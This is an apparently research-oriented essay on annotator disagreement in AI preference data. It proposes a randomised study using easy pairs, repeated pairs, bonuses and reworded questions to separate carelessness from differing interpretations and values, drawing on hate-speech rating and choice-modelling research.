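Demographic characteristics can predict differences between groups, but they are much less informative about individuals. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hate speech. Their model explains each rating by how hateful the comment is, which aspect the question asks about, and how readily the annotator gives high ratings. They then tested whether that readiness depended on whom a comment targeted. Such dependence is called differential rater functioning, a form of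 differential item functioning (DIF) in raters.

Among 4,276 people who had rated comments about both Black and white people, Black annotators typically had 1.42 times the odds of giving a higher rating when a comment targeted Black people instead of white people, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 59%. For white annotators, the odds ratio was 0.97. Individuals within both groups varied widely. Politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation also predicted differences, but income and education didn't.

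Even a reliable group difference doesn't identify its cause. Black annotators may recognise an insult that others miss, which would be a difference in knowledge rather than values. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which analyses the same comments, interprets differences by race as differences in which cues go with higher ratings, not as fixed properties of groups or individuals. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that measurement invariance failed across hate speech raters of different ages and personalities, but notes that this doesn't directly show how their beliefs differ.

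Group differences can be larger on political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians favoured keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48% favoured treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, while 65% of those from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Guessing someone's view from their group would be more accurate than chance but still wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. Demographics may be even less useful for predicting how people judge everyday AI answers, since Raj found that they explained very little of the variation in how generously PRISM participants rated.

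### Pluralism by default or tests first?

Chua and colleagues want to preserve every answer that is valid from some legitimate point of view. They argue that once a developer reduces the votes to a single score, nobody can tell a bad answer from a good one that fewer people chose. Zhang and colleagues also object to treating dissent as noise, and train their models on all the votes instead of the majority's choice.

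Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should first establish that the votes measure preferences. If people disagree because they read "helpful" differently, a personalised model would treat the effect of a badly worded question as a difference in values. Because full testing is expensive, they suggest testing a small subset of items. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that using such tests to filter or weight votes improves reward models.

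The case for pluralism is strongest when developers would otherwise delete votes. Keeping a minority's votes, with a record of who cast them, is easy and lets someone test explanations for the disagreement later. Requiring only dissenters to prove that their votes reflect values would also be unfair, because the majority may have misread the question too. But developers can keep votes without claiming that they reflect values, and that claim needs tests of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

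How much testing a developer needs depends on the decision. If annotators disagree about response length, the developer can let each user choose, and it hardly matters whether the annotators had different tastes or imagined different users. A rule about which requests to refuse applies to everyone, so mistaking disagreement caused by a confusing guideline for moral disagreement could do more harm.

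When a prompt is ambiguous, the model can ask the user what they meant, but current evaluations may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues examined the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. They found six ambiguous prompts where one of the models had asked for clarification, and that response lost in five.

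## What study could tell carelessness, inattention and values apart?

A developer who relies on one test can easily reach the wrong conclusion. Easy pairs expose an annotator who doesn't read the answers, but not one who interprets "helpful" in an unusual way. Repeated pairs show whether an annotator votes consistently, but someone who always picks the longer answer will also do that. If the same people take all the tests, the developer can check each interpretation against the other results.

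The study below is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have used separately, and the numbers of people and pairs are only examples. Each of 400 annotators judges 50 pairs in one session and 50 about a month later:

| Type of pair | First session | Second session | What the votes help to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rewrites | 32 | 16 of the same pairs with positions swapped, and 16 new ones | Each annotator's weights, and how stable her votes are |
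| Easy pairs with a known answer | 10 | 10 new ones | The lapse rate |
| Ordinary pairs of model answers | 8 | 8 new ones | Whether the weights predict votes on natural text |

The two answers in every rewritten pair differ in length. Coverage and warmth vary independently of length, and in some pairs the answers match on one of the two. In half of the easy pairs, the longer answer is the bad one. All annotators judge the same pairs in a random order, and the software records how long each vote takes. If the answers average 150 words, each session involves about an hour of reading.

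The developer should assign pairs to annotators rather than let them choose. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let people decide whether to choose among three, four or six options at a time. About 30% took the largest sets, and the people whose earlier choices were least noisy were the most likely to do so. If careful annotators also volunteer for hard pairs, their votes may look noisier than those of careless annotators who stick to easy ones.

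Two short additions would make the results easier to interpret. Before the first session, annotators could say how much they value coverage, brevity and warmth. Fiebig and colleagues report that Harris and Keane roughly doubled one measure of a choice model's fit by letting average tastes depend on answers to such questions. Annotators could also rate how hard they found some pairs, as respondents did for every choice in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*. A person who finds nearly everything hard but makes no mistakes on the easy pairs probably has weak preferences.

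### Changing effort and the question

In the first session, everyone receives ordinary pay and answers the vague question "Which answer is more helpful?" In the second, the developer randomly assigns 100 people to each of four conditions:

| | Vague question | Precise question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 100 people | 100 people |
| Bonus for care | 100 people | 100 people |

The bonus might be $5 for getting at least nine of the ten easy pairs right. Annotators know that some pairs have a clearly correct answer, but not which ones. The developer shouldn't pay them for agreeing with each other, because they could then earn more by guessing what the majority likes.

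A time limit would also change effort, but the results would be harder to interpret. Annotators need about 75 seconds to read 300 words, so a 20-second limit would force them to skim. They could then see which answer is longer without finding out which one covers more.

A bonus for care should reduce lapses or raise λ. If that is all it does, every weight should grow by the same factor and the direction of the weights should stay the same. Here are two invented results for people who receive the bonus:

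| | Coverage | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session, ordinary pay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second session, if people only become less noisy | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second session, if people also read further | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the second row, all the weights are 50% larger, which fits a rise in λ. In the third, only the weight on coverage has grown. People can judge length at a glance but have to read to find the useful points, so the bonus has probably changed which features they notice. If so, some of what looked like a preference for brevity came from skimming.

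A developer who gets the third result has to decide which weights to train on. Votes from careful readers are a better guide to what people want from an answer they will read in full. But if most users skim, the hurried votes may reflect their experience more accurately.

The 200 people on ordinary pay show how much the weights would have changed anyway, for example through practice. Comparing the two groups' changes removes that effect.

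The model needs a separate lapse rate, which the easy pairs help to estimate, because lapses don't shrink all weights equally. Suppose an annotator has weights of 3 and 0.5 on two features, judges pairs that differ by one unit on one feature at a time, and lapses on a fifth of them, choosing at random. A logit model without lapses would estimate the weights at about 1.8 and 0.4, so their ratio would fall from 6 to about 4.6. A bonus that only eliminated lapses would then seem to change her tastes.

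The second mistake is to fit one set of weights to everyone. Suppose all annotators have a weight of 1 on coverage, while half have a weight of 3 on brevity and the other half have a weight of 0. On pairs that differ by one unit on a single feature, 73% choose the answer with better coverage and 73% choose the shorter answer, so the pooled weights are nearly equal. If everyone's λ doubles, these shares become 88% and 75%, and the pooled weight on brevity drops to 0.55 times the pooled weight on coverage, even though nobody's tastes have changed. The developer should instead fit a mixed logit and test whether one multiplier on everybody's weights explains the effect of the bonus.

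### Effort, fatigue and complexity in choice experiments

*Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1999; published in a journal in 2001) gives a theoretical reason to expect that effort changes only λ. In its model, people have limited mental effort and put more of it into choices where choosing better would gain them more. They choose at random if they make no effort, because all the options look the same, and they see the differences in value more clearly as they try harder, although a complex task makes this harder.

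They measure complexity by entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −∑ⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of choosing option j. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all are equally likely. Swait and Adamowicz let λ depend on entropy in ten data sets, which significantly improved the fit in eight. Four of the ten data sets covered real choices, such as yogurt purchases and commuting in São Paulo, and six covered hypothetical ones.

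Harder choices weren't always noisier. In four of the eight data sets, noise was greatest at intermediate entropy, and in the other four it fell steadily as entropy rose. In an experiment on frozen orange juice, for instance, the estimates imply that λ falls from 1 at zero entropy to about 0.4 at an entropy of 0.54, then rises to 1.8 at 1.25. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when a choice is difficult, or that very similar options leave little room for noise.

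Swait and Adamowicz's entropy measure of complexity would work poorly for annotators comparing two answers. With two options, entropy depends only on the difference in value, β·d, so letting λ vary with entropy only changes the shape of the logit curve. A developer couldn't tell whether close calls change how people choose or whether the errors simply don't follow a Gumbel distribution. The developer should use a measure of complexity that can be taken independently, such as the number of words or the number of features that differ. Swait and Adamowicz also assumed that everyone had the same tastes, and they acknowledge that some of the effect they attribute to scale may be due to differences in taste.

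Experiments that vary complexity are more informative. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 people to versions of a choice experiment. Some versions gave the options the same level on several features, so people had fewer differences to weigh, and some used colour to highlight the levels. These changes could make the task easier, improve consistency and reduce dropout. This is a good reason to let some rewritten pairs differ in only one or two features. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* describes a five-arm experiment testing whether such changes also affect how many features people attend to, which would change the direction of their weights.

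Complexity can affect a study's conclusions as well as its precision. In *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) found that complexity altered welfare estimates, which express in money how much people gain or lose from a change.

The evidence on incentives gives less support to the idea that effort changes only λ. Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2018), in *Attention, Information Processing and Choice in Incentive-Aligned Choice Experiments*, tracked people's eyes while varying the chance that they would get what they chose. As this chance rose from zero to certainty, people looked at the information more carefully and completely. They also became more sensitive to price and less interested in novelty, so the incentive changed the direction of their weights.

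Yang and colleagues' treatment probably gave people a reason to pay attention and also made the outcome feel closer and more real. They use the second effect to explain the shift in tastes. A bonus for accuracy on easy pairs should mainly affect attention, because it leaves the consequences of the other votes unchanged. But an annotator who starts reading every answer to the end may still notice features she used to miss.

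They also found that when a question with a high chance of counting came first, it affected attention throughout the questionnaire. The proposed study therefore offers no bonus in the first session and later offers it to only some people, instead of switching it on and off for everyone.

Fatigue could also change which features people use. Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, analysed 3,942 choices by 280 people, who each saw up to 16 sets of orange juices. The best-fitting model had three patterns of weights. In one, people used most of the information, while in the others they relied on much less, such as the brand and whether the juice was sweetened. Swait and Adamowicz conclude that people moved towards relying on a few such features as they worked through more complex choices. If tired annotators do the same, a single multiplier will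 not describe fatigue.

The published estimates give only weak support for that conclusion. They imply that the effect of accumulated complexity peaks about halfway through the 16 choices and almost vanishes by the end, which is not what steadily increasing fatigue would produce. The model also treats every choice as coming from a different person, so the three patterns may partly reflect people with different but stable tastes. Swait and Adamowicz cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether fatigue matters much, and some people may improve with practice.

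To learn how long a session should be, a developer could vary its length. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) did this in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, letting λ depend on the number of choices and the number of options.

### Making the question precise

The precise question should specify which considerations count and leave annotators to weigh them. For the necklace prompt, it could be "Which answer better helps the user decide, counting its useful points and the time it takes to read, but not its tone?" An annotator who took "helpful" to mean supportive would then know to ignore warmth, but would still have to decide whether three more points are worth two hundred more words.

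If annotators disagreed about coverage and brevity because they read "helpful" differently, their weights on these features should be more alike in the group with the precise question than in the group with the vague one. If the weights are just as far apart in both groups, different readings of the word are an unlikely cause.

Warmth needs a further step, because the precise question would hide both a real preference for warm answers and a different reading of "helpful". At the end of the second session, all annotators therefore return to eight rewritten pairs and say which answer the AI should give the user. An annotator who had only read "helpful" as "supportive" might choose the more informative answer, while one who wants a warmer AI would choose the warmer answer.

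The developer has to look at individuals' weights as well as the average, because the average stays the same if as many people move towards warmth as away from it. Some of the people with the most unusual votes in the first session will move even if the question doesn't change, so finding that they moved the most is not enough to show that the new question caused it. Suppose individuals' true rates of picking the shorter answer average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. People who picked it on 70% of 32 pairs would average about 67% the next time, because luck contributed to the first figure. The developer can measure the size of this effect in the group that kept the vague question.

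### What each explanation predicts

These predictions are for annotators who fit one explanation and no other:

| Part of the study | Carelessness | Passing inattention | Weak preference | Different readings | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | Errors on up to half | A few errors | Almost no errors | Almost no errors | Almost no errors |
| Same pair a month later | Agrees with herself about half the time, or nearly always if she follows a rule | Agrees slightly less often than a careful person | Agrees a little more than half the time | Usually agrees | Usually agrees |
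| Weights on the rewrites | All near zero, or one large weight on something easy to see | Slightly too small, with nearly the usual ratios | All small | Unusual ratios or signs | Unusual ratios or signs |
| Reading time | Unrelated to length | Too short on a few pairs | Rises with length | Rises with length | Rises with length |
| Bonus for care | Fewer errors, and real preferences may appear | Fewer errors and slightly larger weights | Little change | Little change | Little change |
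| Precise question | No change | No change | Little change | Differences shrink | Differences over coverage and brevity remain |
| "Which answer should the AI give?" | Random, or follows the same rule | Mostly follows her preferences | Close to even | Differences mostly disappear | Differences remain |

No single row separates all five explanations. For instance, carelessness and weak preference can look the same on the rewrites but not on the easy pairs. Only the last two rows separate different readings from different values, so without the precise question and the final one, collecting more votes would not distinguish them.

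The bonus can also help explain why an attentive annotator has small weights, a question the table leaves out. She may care little about the differences, or she may find them hard to judge. If extra effort makes her votes much more consistent, difficulty was probably part of the reason. If it makes no difference, weak preference becomes more likely, though some people may be unable to judge better even with more effort.

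Many annotators will fit more than one column. Someone who prefers brief answers may also lapse on a tenth of the pairs. Instead of sorting people into five types, the developer can estimate each annotator's lapse rate, weights and response to each treatment.

### How many votes are enough?

Suppose an annotator has no overall leaning between short and long answers, so that she picks the short one about half the time. The 95% margin of error on her share after n comparisons is

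1.96 × √(0.25/n)

The margin of error is 17 percentage points for 32 comparisons and 10 points for 100. If an annotator picks the short answer on 60% of 32 pairs, her true rate could be between about 43% and 77%. Two annotators who each judged 32 pairs would have to differ by about 24 points before the difference exceeded its margin of error.

Groups need far fewer votes from each person. These margins assume that individuals' true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points:

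| Whose share of short answers | Comparisons per person | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 32 | ±17 points |
| One annotator | 100 | ±10 points |
| One annotator | 400 | ±5 points |
| A group of 100 | 32 | ±4 points |
| All 400 annotators | 32 | ±2 points |

Once each person has made 32 choices, most of the uncertainty about the group comes from who is in it, so recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people for more choices. Fiebig and colleagues also warn that fitting a separate model for each person makes "stringent requirements of the data".

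The first session makes the randomised comparisons more precise. If the developer used only the second session to compare the 200 people with a bonus to the 200 without one, the difference in their shares would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing how much each person changed since the first session reduces this to about 2 points, if tastes are otherwise stable.

The effect on λ should also be measurable. Suppose λ varies between people by about 50%, and typical rewritten pairs split a person's votes 73 to 27. A bonus that raised everyone's λ by 20% would then produce a difference of nearly three standard errors in the second session alone. Cutting the lapse rate from 20% to 10% would produce a difference on the easy pairs of three standard errors if a few people guess on every pair, and six if everyone lapses occasionally.

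These margins apply only to votes on the pairs in the study. If all the prompts were about gifts, even 400 annotators would reveal little about how people judge medical advice. The developer should therefore spread the rewrites over many subjects. If 48 prompts weren't enough, the developer could give different groups of annotators different blocks of pairs.

Judgments about individual annotators could still be wrong. Even if none of the 400 annotators cared about length, about 20 would by chance pick the shorter answer on at most 10 or at least 22 of the 32 pairs, which could look like a real preference. The developer shouldn't exclude anyone because of one such result. Repeated errors on easy pairs, together with reading times that don't depend on length, would be much better grounds.

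The study would collect 40,000 votes, not counting the final question. At 50 cents each, the rate implied by Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget, the votes would cost $20,000, plus up to $1,000 in bonuses. If a quarter of the people don't return for the second session, the developer needs to recruit about 530 to end up with 400.

### A cheaper version for an existing pipeline

A developer who employs 50 annotators to judge 500 pairs each can get some of this information by adding 20 repeats and 20 easy pairs per person. At 50 cents a vote, these 2,000 extra judgments add $1,000 to a budget of $12,500. If the annotators work for several weeks, they can judge the repeats in later sessions without being invited back. Recording who cast each vote and how long it took costs almost nothing.

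The developer can also test the wording of the question during ordinary work. All 50 annotators use the current wording for their first 250 pairs, then 25 of them, chosen at random, switch to a more precise one. With so few people, comparing the two groups after the switch would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on how often they pick the longer answer. Comparing each annotator's later votes with their own earlier ones reduces the margin to about 2 points, under the same assumptions as before. The developer could test a bonus for careful work in the same way on a later batch.

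Without rewrites, the developer would learn much less about taste. If there is money for one more component, a few dozen rewritten pairs that separate coverage from length would be a sensible choice, since every annotator can judge the same pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider it an open question how much testing is needed to noticeably improve the data. A developer could investigate this by training one reward model on all the votes and another on votes weighted by test results, then comparing how well each predicts new votes by careful annotators.

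### What the full study assumes

The full study assumes that the bonus changes how carefully people judge, but not what they want. If the bonus also made them care more about the task, all their weights would grow together and the developer would mistake stronger preferences for less noise. The developer also cannot use the bonus to measure the level of anyone's λ before it was offered.

Annotators might also learn to recognise the easy pairs, then earn the bonus by taking care on those while hurrying through the rest. If the bonus improves accuracy on the easy pairs but doesn't affect reading times or consistency on the rewrites, they are probably doing this, and the lapse rate estimated from the easy pairs will understate the rate on the others.

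People who return after a month may be more conscientious than people who don't. The developer can compare the two groups' first-session votes, but can't observe how those who didn't return would have responded to the bonus. If more people drop out of one condition than another, even the randomised comparisons may be biased.

The study also assumes that every annotator is a person making their own judgments, because an automated respondent could earn the bonus and follow the precise question too.

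A disagreement that remains after the precise question and the final question could still come from different factual beliefs or different imagined users. To test for these, the developer could give a random half of the annotators evidence on how much people read, and describe the user to a separately chosen random half. Combined with the original four conditions, this would make 16 groups of 25 people. The developer could still estimate the average effect of each change by comparing 200 people with 200, but would learn little about how the changes combine.
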